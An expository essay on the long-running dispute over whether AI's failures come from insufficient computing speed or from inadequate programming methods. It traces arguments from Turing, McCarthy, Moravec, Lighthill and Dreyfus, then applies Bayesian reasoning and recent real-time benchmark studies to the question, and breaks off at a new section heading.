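# Do the failures of today's machines show that computers are too slow?

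## The dispute over whether speed or programming holds machines back

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do mental work that people do. Electronic computers have beaten people at arithmetic since the 1940s, but for decades they did badly at most other mental work, including things any child can do, such as recognizing a face or following a story. Researchers have argued about why since at least 1950, and have given three main answers.

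The slowness claim is that machines fall short of human mental powers because they compute too slowly or too little. On this view, the brain is simply a much bigger computer than any that researchers have had to work with. The programming claim is that existing machines are fast enough, but people don't know how to program them. A third answer is that speed alone would never be enough. Some who give this answer think that a computer cannot have a mind at any speed. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (2007) names the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose among those who deny that computers can do what people do. Others make the milder point that running a bad program on a faster machine produces the same bad answer in less time.

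These answers overlap more than the people giving them tend to admit. The slowness claim is that machines will keep failing unless they get faster, and the programming claim is that they don't need more speed. Whether speed would be enough is a separate question. McCarthy, for example, held the programming claim and also thought that speed alone would achieve nothing. He reports that some of his colleagues thought machines needed both much more speed and new ideas. A good part of the dispute comes from confusing whether speed is needed with whether it is enough.

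### What "too slow" can mean

Compute is the amount of calculation a machine does or can do. Older writers measured computer speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. The usual unit now is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of those a machine does each second. Some instructions do arithmetic, such as addition, but others jump to another part of the program or fetch a number from memory, so MIPS can't be converted exactly to FLOP/s.

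Speed determines how long a calculation takes, and memory determines whether the machine can hold it at all. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a rule of thumb of one megabyte of memory per MIPS. At that ratio, a computer needs about a second to run through its entire memory once, a wait that people tolerate. Apple's first Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, and buyers thought it very fast. A later model with the same speed and four megabytes could run far larger programs, but Moravec calls it intolerably slow.

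Cost also determines which machine a researcher gets to use. "Existing computers" can mean the fastest in the world or the ones a researcher has at hand, and in this dispute the two have sometimes differed in speed by a factor of a hundred.

In the 1950s, programming meant writing out instructions by hand. Researchers now more often design a network of adjustable numbers and a recipe for training it on examples, and the machine sets the numbers. "Method" covers both, since it means everything about a system except its hardware and data. Training also divides compute into training compute, the calculation done once to produce a model, and inference compute, the calculation done each time somebody uses it. Moravec described this split in 1998. He imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any a robot could carry, that would process the training examples and copy the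 results into any number of robots. A computer can therefore be too slow to run a good program or too slow to produce one.

### The programming claim from Turing to McCarthy

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave early numerical estimates for the claim that programming, rather than speed, holds machines back. His standard of success was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. How much computing capacity would a machine need to succeed?

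Turing first considered how much memory a machine would need to play the imitation game. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity ranged from 10 billion to 1,000 trillion binary digits. Turing favored the lower estimates and thought most of the capacity was probably used for visual impressions. He would have been surprised if the game required more than a billion digits, half the number he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It was already practicable to build a machine that stored ten million.

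Turing was less worried about speed. He thought it probably didn't need to increase at all, because the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. The argument is flawed because it compares one component with one cell, while a brain has tens of billions of cells working at the same time and a computer of 1950 took its steps more or less one by one. Turing said the thousandfold margin could cover "losses of speed arising in many ways", but he did not work out how large the loss from working one step at a time might be.

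The remaining problem was writing the program. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that pace for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". They would write about 1.1 billion digits, enough to fill the billion-digit store by hand. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. This would save the programmers a great deal of work, but it would shift some of that work to the machine, since learning also takes calculation. Turing did not estimate how much calculation it would take.

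A year later Turing was more cautious about the hardware. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that the computers of the day probably lacked the storage to imitate a brain, though they might well have the speed. He thought the job would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester, where he worked. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, quotes another speaker in the series, the Manchester engineer Freddie Williams, who said that storing 500,000 digits with the best devices then available would take at least 500 cathode-ray tubes or tubes of mercury. Turing had allowed 2,000 times as many digits for the imitation game.

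Turing compared the programmer to someone on a desert island who wants to write a treatise about family life on Mars. The writer has too little paper and would not know what to write anyway. Turing thought the ignorance was the more fundamental problem and the lack of paper only a technical or financial one. He conceded that machines would need more memory, so his claim that programming, not hardware, was the obstacle applied mainly to speed.

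The best-known statement of the claim came four years later in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which set out the field's program of work. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer finding out how to make machines use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They granted that the speeds and memories of existing computers might be insufficient for many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that the major obstacle was "not lack of machine capacity, but our inability to write programs" that made full use of the machines they had. The group understood hardware, since one of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed IBM's 701, a large commercial computer. They gave no estimate of how much capacity the higher functions need, and calling programming the major obstacle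 did not rule out capacity as a lesser one.

McCarthy later dropped the hedge. In the 2007 article, a set of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy answered the question of whether computers are fast enough to be intelligent. His opinion was that the computers of thirty years earlier, about 1977, had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". A typical AI laboratory at that time had a computer of roughly 1 MIPS.

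McCarthy argued that whenever people do better than computers at some task, or computers need a great deal of calculation to do as well as people, the designers do not yet understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He thought chess programs, for example, had reached grandmaster level by substituting calculation for understanding, and he expected that better understanding would one day produce human-level chess programs that calculate far less.

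The rule leaves very little room for counterevidence, because it treats both failures and successes that relied on heavy computing as signs of ignorance. No observation of a struggling machine could therefore count in favor of the claim that computers are too slow. McCarthy may still have been right, but support for his view has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from a program that gets human-level results on an old computer. The chess prediction is useful because people can check it.

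### Moravec's case that the machines were too slow

Moravec, whose adviser at Stanford was McCarthy, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, largely from working with one of the computers in question. Moravec was trying to make a vehicle find its way around obstacles with a television camera. The program, described in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), did only the calculation needed to follow objects from one image to the next and judge their distance, yet it took several minutes per image. Judging whether a change had helped often meant processing tens of images, which took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, stretching a run to days or weeks, so Moravec could not reasonably try them. Many of these ideas, such as taking pictures at shorter intervals, needed very little new programming.

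Moravec concluded that the machines were "a hundred thousand to a million times too slow". He based the figure on two rough comparisons with the nervous system, one of which started from the eye. He applied it only to functions for which people are specially wired, most clearly seeing and hearing. He did not extend it to symbolic mathematics, where an MIT program was already better in many ways than most people experienced in the subject.

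Moravec offered an explanation for why so few researchers had said this. Many had suspected early on that computers were much too small, he wrote, but the idea was later "swept under the rug". He put this down partly to wishful thinking and partly to the fact that nobody could do anything about the problem. Raising it might also have made AI look impractical and cost the field its funding. Moravec worked in the field, but he was guessing at his colleagues' motives and gave no evidence.

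Moravec argued in the essay that faster computers would help researchers find the methods for making machines smarter. He compared this to the history of flight. Early inventors struggled with engines too weak for their weight, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers could then refine the aerodynamics by working on bad airplanes that at least left the ground. Similarly, a much faster computer would let researchers try wasteful schemes, compare them, and improve the ones that worked. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he later described the computer he had wanted as a platform on which to evolve the algorithms.

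In 1976 Moravec expected falling prices to close the gap in about ten years, but they did not, at least for AI. By his later account, the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an AI program "barely budged from 1 MIPS". This was because laboratories used the progress to buy cheaper machines, and more of them, instead of faster ones. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), AI researchers used $10 million computers in the mid-1960s, $1 million computers in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of that decade, all running at around 1 MIPS. In 1976 the largest scientific computers were already about 100 times as fast as the standard AI machine, but physicists and chemists had those.

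Moravec attributed most of the stall to necessity, and some of it to "a lingering opinion that the early machines really should have been powerful enough". He suspected that the belief that programming was the obstacle had helped prolong the failures it was meant to explain.

The stall in computing power for AI ended after 1990. The power available to individual AI programs doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998, and in the same years machines began to read print, recognize speech and drive long distances. Moravec took this as confirmation that slow computers had held AI back. The timing fits, but the methods also changed, as programs that learned from examples replaced hand-tuned ones. Moravec thought learning would matter more as computers grew, so he saw the change in method as partly a result of the speed, though the timing alone cannot show that. The evidence from chess is just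 as ambiguous. Chess was the visible exception to the stall because computer companies kept lending their best machines to it, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining 200 million positions a second. Moravec saw the win as an example of what happens when a field gets enough computing power, while McCarthy thought calculation had been used in place of ideas.

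### McCarthy's comments of May 1976

Moravec and McCarthy had this argument in writing at the start. The first version of Moravec's essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), is dated May 12. McCarthy's reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives as a short computer file dated May 29.

McCarthy doubted Moravec's conclusions in general. He wrote that there was no guarantee that current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence or vision "with even a billion times the present processing power", which was a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, "and perhaps human-level vision", the problem Moravec was working on. But he conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include the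 million-fold increase" that Moravec proposed.

The three statements are consistent, despite the concession. A brilliant program for a 1976 computer might exist and still be much harder to find than an inefficient program for a computer a million times faster. On that reading, McCarthy and Moravec disagreed about what was possible but partly agreed about which approach would succeed soonest.

Moravec had written that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, which rely on enormous amounts of calculation rather than cleverness, but that the machines of the time made them impractical. McCarthy called this "simply false", but Moravec kept the sentence in the 1978 version.

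McCarthy also used Moravec's own estimates against him. By those estimates, the laboratory's computer should take 160,000 seconds, or a little under two days, to fully process one picture of a million points. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model, the KL-10, should take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. So a brute-force solution to the vision problem "should be demonstrable", since a program held back only by the machine's speed could finish over a weekend.

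This is a very good objection, and Moravec's essay offers at most a partial reply. Moravec needed tens of images to tell whether a change to a program had helped. At 160,000 seconds per image, even ten take more than eighteen days. A patient researcher can run a known program at that rate, but it is too slow for finding an unknown one. This reply depends on the program being unknown, however, which was McCarthy's point. The slowness claim therefore survives only as a claim about research, that slow machines kept people from finding the methods.

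McCarthy's case was also incomplete. The brain is proof that something with its computing power can see and reason, but not that a program could do the same with a millionth of that power, which was Moravec's estimate of what computers then had. McCarthy's comments contain no argument that such a program exists. Moravec complained that researchers were looking for solutions that needed less computing power "even where there is no evidence that they exist", and in 1976 neither man could point to a working example.

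### The question in December 2026

Both men were explaining why machines failed at most of what people do easily. Machines still fail at some of it, but AI systems now outperform people at much mental work. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, on a widely cited measure from the evaluation group METR, the best models progressed from programming tasks that take a person 30 seconds to ones that take about 12 hours by February 2026. But Lee also points out that such tests use well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check, unlike much human work. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use, that performance on real research work falls well below what the test trends suggest. METR found in November 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to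 the most important stages of training new models entirely on its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Whether speed is to blame is therefore a question about these remaining failures as well as the old ones, and the answers may differ. Even if a machine of 1976 was too slow to see, a model of 2026 that mismanages a long project may lack something other than speed.

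## What a machine's failure can tell us about its speed

How well a machine does a task depends on its compute, method and data. A weakness in any of them can cause a failure, and the failures look alike from outside. A vision program of 1976 that couldn't find a chair in a picture may have needed more calculation than its computer could do in a reasonable time. It may also have been searching for the wrong features. We can conclude from the failure that the machine was too slow only if we assume that the method and data were good enough. Blaming the programming instead requires assuming that the machine was fast enough.

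Sometimes people know that the extra premise is true. *Fast Thinking* (Dennett, 1987) gives the example of weather forecasting. Meteorologists understood the equations, but even the largest supercomputers could not solve them accurately in time for a useful forecast. Face recognition was different, because nobody had comparable equations for it.

### The odds before and after a test

Suppose a program fails to recognize faces and, for simplicity, that it had all the data it needed. Then it lacks only speed, only the right method, or both. Suppose each of these hypotheses starts with a probability of one third. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies each probability by the probability of the failure under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. Failure was certain under all three hypotheses, so each stays at one third, even after a hundred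 more failures of the same program on the same machine.

Now suppose somebody reruns the same program with 1,000 times the compute. If only speed was lacking, the rerun will probably work. Call it 80%, since a thousandfold increase might still be too small. If the method is bad, success is unlikely whether or not the machine was also too slow, so say 5%. These percentages are invented, but they show how the reasoning goes (results rounded):

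| Hypothesis | After the original failure | If the rerun works | If the rerun fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only speed is lacking | 33% | 89% | 10% |
| Only the method is lacking | 33% | 6% | 45% |
| Both are lacking | 33% | 6% | 45% |

A rerun that works nearly settles the matter, but one that fails lowers the probability that more speed is needed only from 67% to 55%, because the machine may lack both speed and something else.

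The size of the speed increase matters too. Moravec thought the machines of 1976 were at least 100,000 times too slow for vision. Anyone who believed that would give a program rerun a thousand times faster little chance of success, perhaps 10%, even if speed were the only problem. A failed rerun would then lower the probability that only speed is lacking from 33% to only 32%.

### The slow-running test

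Researchers who don't have a computer 1,000 times as fast can run the one they have for 1,000 times as long. So if a program has enough memory and lacks only speed, it should already be able to produce the right answers, just more slowly. McCarthy put this slow-running test to Moravec in 1976.

The Stanford Cart, the camera-guided vehicle that Moravec was working on at the time, later passed the test in part. A computer in the laboratory processed its images and planned its route. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how, at each stop, the camera slid along a track and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive features, calculated their distances from how far they shifted between pictures, and planned a path around them. The Cart then rolled about a meter and stopped again, taking 10 to 15 minutes per meter. It completed several 20-meter courses,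 swerving around three or four obstacles, in about five hours each. The program found its way correctly, but took more than a thousand times as long as a person, who walks 20 meters in about 15 seconds.

Other runs went wrong, and the causes are hard to separate. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980), the thesis on the project, describes two long, nearly perfect indoor runs and a less successful outdoor one. Outdoors, the program kept underestimating how far the Cart had moved, so it mapped the same obstacles in two places and treated a clear path as blocked. This was partly because the program was so slow that shadows moved by up to half a meter between stops, and it tended to track their sharp edges.

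A faster computer would have fixed the problem with the shadows, but a small change to the software also worked. One step of the program discarded features that seemed to have been matched wrongly, without using the Cart's prediction of where it should be. Moravec added the prediction to that step and ran the program on the pictures from the outdoor run, including those with the moved shadows. Almost all the position errors disappeared. He couldn't try the change on the live Cart because the laboratory had moved into cramped quarters. So both the machine's speed and the method contributed to the failure, and fixing either one might have been enough.

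### Slow machines and unfinished programs

Moravec wrote that, in retrospect, the fault in the Cart's program might count as a trivial bug. It may have survived partly because he managed so few full runs. An interesting run took three to five hours, the battery for the video system lasted at most five hours, and the shared computer was free enough only between 2 and 6 a.m. on some nights and on some weekend mornings. The complete system was ready only two weeks before the laboratory moved.

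The main weakness of the slow-running test is that it only works once somebody has the right program. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, agreed that a powerful enough computer would still need that program, but thought it would be easier to write than some people guessed.

The search for a better program is even slower when each candidate has to be trained. A training run that takes three months on one computer would take 250 years on a computer a thousandth as fast. Nobody would wait that long, especially for a first attempt that probably contains a mistake. So even when a program gives wrong answers however long it runs, slow computers may be the reason nobody has a better one.

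The reply is sound, but people can use it to excuse almost any failure, much as they could use McCarthy's rule to blame any failure on ignorance. Anyone who gives this reply should at least say in advance how much more compute would produce the missing program, and through what kind of training or experiment.

### Abilities that have to work in real time

The slow-running test is also valid only when a late answer is still useful, as it is for a mathematical proof but not for a decision to brake. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, distinguish tasks where the surroundings hardly change while a model computes, and only the quality of its answer matters, from tasks such as robot control and high-frequency trading, where speed matters as much as accuracy.

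Dennett argues that much of what people mean by intelligence is on the fast side of that line. He imagines two physical systems that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world, so Dennett is willing to call the fast one a mind but not the slow one. He thinks speed matters only relative to the surroundings, and he doesn't think anything mysterious happens above some critical speed. In a universe where events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing. But in this universe, he writes, speed is "of the essence". He compares saying that the right program exists but runs too slowly to defending Ronald Reagan's missile shield on the grounds that engineers could certainly write its software, although it would run a thousand times too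 slowly to hit a missile.

One can object that the slow twin is intelligent and merely slow. Dennett himself mentions patients whose brains, some researchers suspected, were normal except for being terribly slowed down, but he answers that the condition is still crippling. Whether "intelligent" is the right word hardly matters for explaining why machines fail, because a program that gives right answers too late to use lacks speed whether or not one calls it a mind.

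Researchers can now build Dennett's slower universe, at least in simulation. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI models play six video games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, from written descriptions of what was happening. In one condition the game paused while the model chose a move, and in the other it kept running. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, took about 19 seconds per response, while a faster model called Jev took about half a second. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When they kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. GPT-6.1-sol did worse in every game when it kept running, and because the tasks were otherwise the same, the cause was lateness.

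However, the models lacked more than speed. Ten of them answered in under a second, but none averaged more than 16.62. The researchers then had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections and write better instructions. The new instructions raised Jev's score to 24.19 with the same model and the same clock.

Results from robots are similarly mixed. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and added controlled delays to their responses. With objects moving at ten centimeters a second in a simulator, a delay of a tenth of a second cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task, but only from 86.5% to 74% on another. The slower responses alone caused these additional failures. But the team first had to find tasks that the models could do when nothing moved, which ruled out several popular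 tests. One leading model, π0.5, has an average success rate of 16.9% on RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen chores in which the scene stays still while the model computes. On a faster computer, π0.5 would make the same wrong movements sooner. It therefore fails the slow-running test, though more compute in training might have made it better.

Even lateness doesn't prove that a machine is slow, because its program may be calculating more than the situation allows. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play the video games Frogger and Snake. A model trained on games that waited for each move lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. The team then trained the same model with the clock running, showed it changes in the game while it was still reasoning, and raised the time pressure gradually. In Snake, at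 the tightest time setting and on the kinds of task used in training, this raised the reward from 2% of the maximum to 85%. The team measured time by how much text the model could generate before the game moved on, so the gain came from the model learning when to stop thinking and not from faster hardware.

### Moravec's argument from the pattern of failures

A single failure fits all three hypotheses, but a pattern of successes and failures across many tasks may fit one better than the others. Moravec's best argument relied on such a pattern. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he estimated that average computers were a million times more powerful than people at arithmetic, about equal to them in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after several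 years of work, and every digit past the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Yet when laboratories attached cameras and arms to their computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

Programmers at the same few laboratories, often using the same computers, produced good algebra programs and hopeless vision programs. Bad programming alone would not easily explain that difference. Moravec explained it by how the brain uses its resources. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organized for both. Moravec estimated that the visual cortex alone makes up about a tenth of the brain. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain does it poorly. A computer with a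 tiny fraction of the brain's power can therefore match people at tasks the brain does inefficiently, such as algebra, but will fail at tasks it does efficiently, such as seeing.

In arithmetic, the extreme case, a computer uses as few switching operations as possible, while a person doing long calculations uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, according to the essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. If a surgeon could rewire the brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would outperform the early computers a millionfold. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) compared calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are possible only when the turbulence dies down. In the same essay, he allowed that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but called the idea preposterous for sensing.

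The argument is strong because it explains the whole ranking of tasks with one quantity, the amount of computing the brain effectively applies to each. It is weaker as a prediction, since Moravec already knew the ranking when he explained it.

Another explanation fits just as well. When programs consisted of instructions that people wrote out, computers of any speed would do best at whatever people could describe. Teachers can state the rules of algebra, so a programmer can copy them into a computer, but nobody can state the rules by which they recognize a face. Marvin Minsky, one of the four proposers of the Dartmouth project, stressed that the skills below conscious awareness are the hardest to reverse-engineer. Moravec accepted part of this explanation, and wrote that processes deep in the subconscious escape observation. The two explanations are hard to separate because the skills that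 have been evolving longest take up a lot of the brain and are also the ones that people can't describe.

Small animals offer one way to distinguish between the explanations. A bee steers by sight with about a million neurons, and nobody can write down its rules either. A robot with as much computing power as a bee should do about as well as the bee if computing power is the obstacle, and much worse if the obstacle is describing the rules. In 1991 Moravec judged that the best robots had just enough computing power to simulate an insect's nervous system, and that they behaved like the simpler invertebrates. That favors slowness, but the comparison is loose because it doesn't include any measurement of what the robots and the animals could do. It also relies on an estimate of an insect's computing power, and such estimates are disputed.

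Learning programs are a better test, since nobody has to describe a skill that a machine can learn from examples. If the lack of a description were the only obstacle, a modern learning program should work on an old computer.

### Two programs on two machines

Stories of progress in AI usually compare an old program on an old machine with a new program on a new one. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes a vision researcher who spent months at Oxford working on clever network designs, until a simple system with vastly more training compute beat them in early 2021. The researcher credited the compute, and found the same idea in Moravec's 1976 essay. The winner was also a different system, so its win alone can't show how much the compute contributed, though the researcher may well be right.

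To find out, one has to try the other two combinations, the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old machine. Given that the old pair fails and the new pair succeeds, there are four possible results:

| Old program, new machine | New program, old machine | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Speed |
| Fails | Works | Method |
| Fails | Fails | Both |
| Works | Works | Either, since a gain in one could replace a gain in the other |

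In the face-recognition example, "only the method" and "both" were equally likely after the rerun failed, at 45% each. Running a new program on the old machine breaks the tie. Suppose the new program has an 80% chance of working if only the method was lacking, and 5% otherwise. The probability of "only the method" then rises to 93% if the program works, and the probability of "both" rises to 70% if it fails.

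The last row of the table is a possibility that none of the three hypotheses covers, and the Cart's outdoor run may have been an example. McCarthy's view that calculation had substituted for understanding in chess also belongs there if a cleverer program could have won on a slower machine. If even the new program fails on the new machine, the comparison is inconclusive, because that result fits all the hypotheses, including the view that no computer could do the task at any speed.

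Real results come in degrees, which makes it harder to divide the credit between the machine and the program. Suppose the old program scores 10 on the old machine and 20 on the new one, while the new program scores 30 on the old machine and 80 on the new one. The faster machine adds 10 points to the old program's score and 50 to the new program's. Of the total gain of 70 points, 40 appear only when both changes are made, so they can't be credited to either the machine or the program alone.

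A learned program needs a computer to train it and a computer to run it, so the experimenter also has to decide which of these to replace with an older one. If a network trained on a computer from 2026 runs well on one from 1998, the old computer was fast enough to run the network, but it might have needed centuries to train it. To test whether it could have done the training, the experimenter has to train the network on the old computer too, or at least with no more compute than it could have supplied. The training data must also be the same, because otherwise the effect of better examples could be mistaken for that of a better method.

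## Arguments from theory that faster machines would not be enough

Experiments can only compare existing programs. Some mathematicians and philosophers have instead tried to show by argument alone that extra speed would achieve little. Some point to how quickly certain calculations grow as problems get larger. Others think machines lack something speed can't supply, such as knowledge of the world or a body.

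### The combinatorial explosion

A chess program can choose a move by trying every legal move, then every reply to each of those, and so on. A typical position offers about 35 choices. Looking four moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move, means examining 1.5 million positions, and looking eight moves ahead means examining 2.25 trillion. Mathematicians call this kind of growth a combinatorial explosion. It means that a machine a million times faster can look only about four moves further ahead:

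log(1,000,000) / log(35) ≈ 3.9

Even the billionfold speedup that McCarthy thought might not be enough would add only about six moves.

The combinatorial explosion was central to the best-known attack on early AI research. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, Lighthill was famous for his work on fluid flow and said he had no previous acquaintance with AI. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey, published with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), led much of British academia to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

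Lighthill thought the field's disappointments had one general cause, researchers' failure to recognize what the combinatorial explosion implied. His clearest example was theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers hoped to prove theorems with general procedures from mathematical logic, but the number of ways to combine statements grew so quickly that it was soon "cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

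In Lighthill's view, the programs that worked contained a lot of human knowledge about one kind of problem. DENDRAL, for example, was fairly good at working out a molecule's structure from measurements of its fragments, because its designers had studied in great detail how the two are related. Lighthill considered this a serious setback for the more ambitious hopes for AI, because the intelligence came from people. A program searching for a route to a goal needed a person to estimate how close each point along the route was to the goal.

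A better program can do the same chess search in far less time. Suppose the program has found one safe move and is examining another. Once it finds that the opponent could reply by capturing its queen for nothing, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. This shortcut, called pruning, never changes the final choice. If the program always tries the best moves first, pruning reduces the number of positions to about twice the square root of the original. Looking eight moves ahead then takes 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, the search would take about 0.015 seconds instead of three hours.

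A better method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. For perfect pruning, the gain is about 750,000 when searching eight moves ahead and more than 900 million when searching twelve. Real programs get only part of this gain because they have to guess which moves are best. Pruning also makes faster machines more useful, because a millionfold speedup then lets a program search almost eight moves further ahead instead of four.

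Searching even four moves deeper makes a chess program much stronger. Around 1980 Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, had versions of it play each other at different search depths. Each extra move added roughly 200 rating points, though less at the greatest depths he tried. At 200 points a move, four moves add 800 points, which is the difference between a good club player and a world champion.

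A program can also stop searching early if it can judge who is winning. Lighthill assumed that such judgments had to come from people, but Arthur Samuel's checkers program was already improving its own by playing against itself in the 1950s. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned to judge chess positions entirely from games against itself, beat one of the strongest conventional programs while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. But it did far more calculation on each position and had played tens of millions of practice games. The combinatorial explosion is therefore a good argument against searching blindly, but a much weaker argument that faster machines would not be enough.

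Lighthill's specific judgments have proved wrong. He wrote that reading handwriting seemed "completely out of reach" and that the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". He also expected little of machine translation. Computers now do all three well, mostly with networks that learn from examples. Lighthill had considered learning, but thought the combinatorial explosion would limit it to tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

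Some of his evidence even supports the claim that computers are too slow. He listed limited computer power among the reasons robots worked only in toy settings, such as a table with colored blocks, and he was discouraged by how much computer time they needed to tell everyday objects apart.

### Whether brute-force solutions were already known

Three years after the report, McCarthy rejected Moravec's claim that most AI problems had known brute-force solutions, but the two may have meant different things by a brute-force solution. Chess has one in the strictest sense, since a program could in principle examine every possible game. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games. A machine a million times faster would still take as long to examine them all as the original machine would take to examine 10^114.

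Moravec was asking for a millionfold speedup, so he can't have meant solutions of that kind. He seems to have meant programs that are wasteful but not hopeless, such as one that applies every operation to every part of a picture. In his estimate for vision, he allowed for a sixteenfold saving because a program could skip some of that work. McCarthy, commenting on the essay, said the saving should be larger. Neither supported his figure with a calculation.

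Moravec wrote that finding the best way to assemble a set of parts usually takes time that grows exponentially with their number, but that designers can avoid most of this by working in stages. If a machine has 30 parts with ten options for each, testing every combination would take 10^30 trials. Designing six groups of five parts separately takes only 600,000 trials, plus some work to fit the groups together. The result will probably be bigger and less efficient than the best possible design. Moravec thought evolution had built animals this way, from molecules to cells to organs, and that engineers with fast enough computers could tolerate the same inefficiency.

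McCarthy's objection is strongest for problems where nobody can say what would count as a solution. Brute-force search needs a set of candidates and a test that picks out the right one. In chess, checkmate provides the test. In 1976 nobody could write a test that a computer could use to check whether it had understood a story, so a faster computer would have had nothing definite to search for.

Large collections of examples later provided usable tests. A program can check its guess about a photograph against a person's label, or its guess about the next word of a text against the actual next word. Networks trained this way now recognize objects and speech. The training takes far more calculation than any computer of 1976 could have done in a reasonable time, so Moravec was right that faster computers were needed. But McCarthy had good reason to deny that the solutions were already known,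 because backpropagation, the usual procedure for training such networks, came into wide use only after 1986.

### Skill and context

Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticizing AI in the 1960s, thought that researchers had misunderstood how people think. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that people mostly don't think by applying rules to facts. A chess master, for example, sees which part of the board matters before starting to count through moves, and doesn't count through more of them than a computer does.

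Language raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of a child who finds his toy box in "the pen". A reader knows that this means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A programmer could add a rule for such cases, but the rule would have exceptions in other contexts, and the program would need further rules to recognize those. Dreyfus thought the need for further rules would never end. A faster computer could go through more facts and rules in the same time, but it would still have to work out which ones were relevant.

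Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, later described how people acquire a skill. Learner drivers change gear at the speed the instructor tells them, while experienced drivers go by the sound and feel of the car and often can't state a rule. On their account, the rules that experts give to programmers are rules for beginners.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that when something happens, a thinker has to decide which beliefs to change, and almost any belief might turn out to be relevant. This is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Solving it exactly is intractable in general, meaning the work grows too fast for any realistic computer. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, classes Fodor's argument as a claim that machines may be limited, because it doesn't include the claim that people always solve the problem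 exactly. If people get by with shortcuts that sometimes fail, machines could do the same.

Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of explicit rules. The networks that replaced them learn from many cases and apply no rules that anyone has written down, which is close to how he described skill. He doubted that networks would generalize as people do unless they also had something like human bodies and needs. He was too pessimistic about written language, since language models have no bodies and easily work out which pen Bar-Hillel meant. His doubt is still reasonable for physical skills, given how often a leading robot model fails at simulated kitchen chores. But even where Dreyfus's argument holds, it is mainly an argument for a different method, and it doesn't establish how much computing power that method needs.

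### Knowledge

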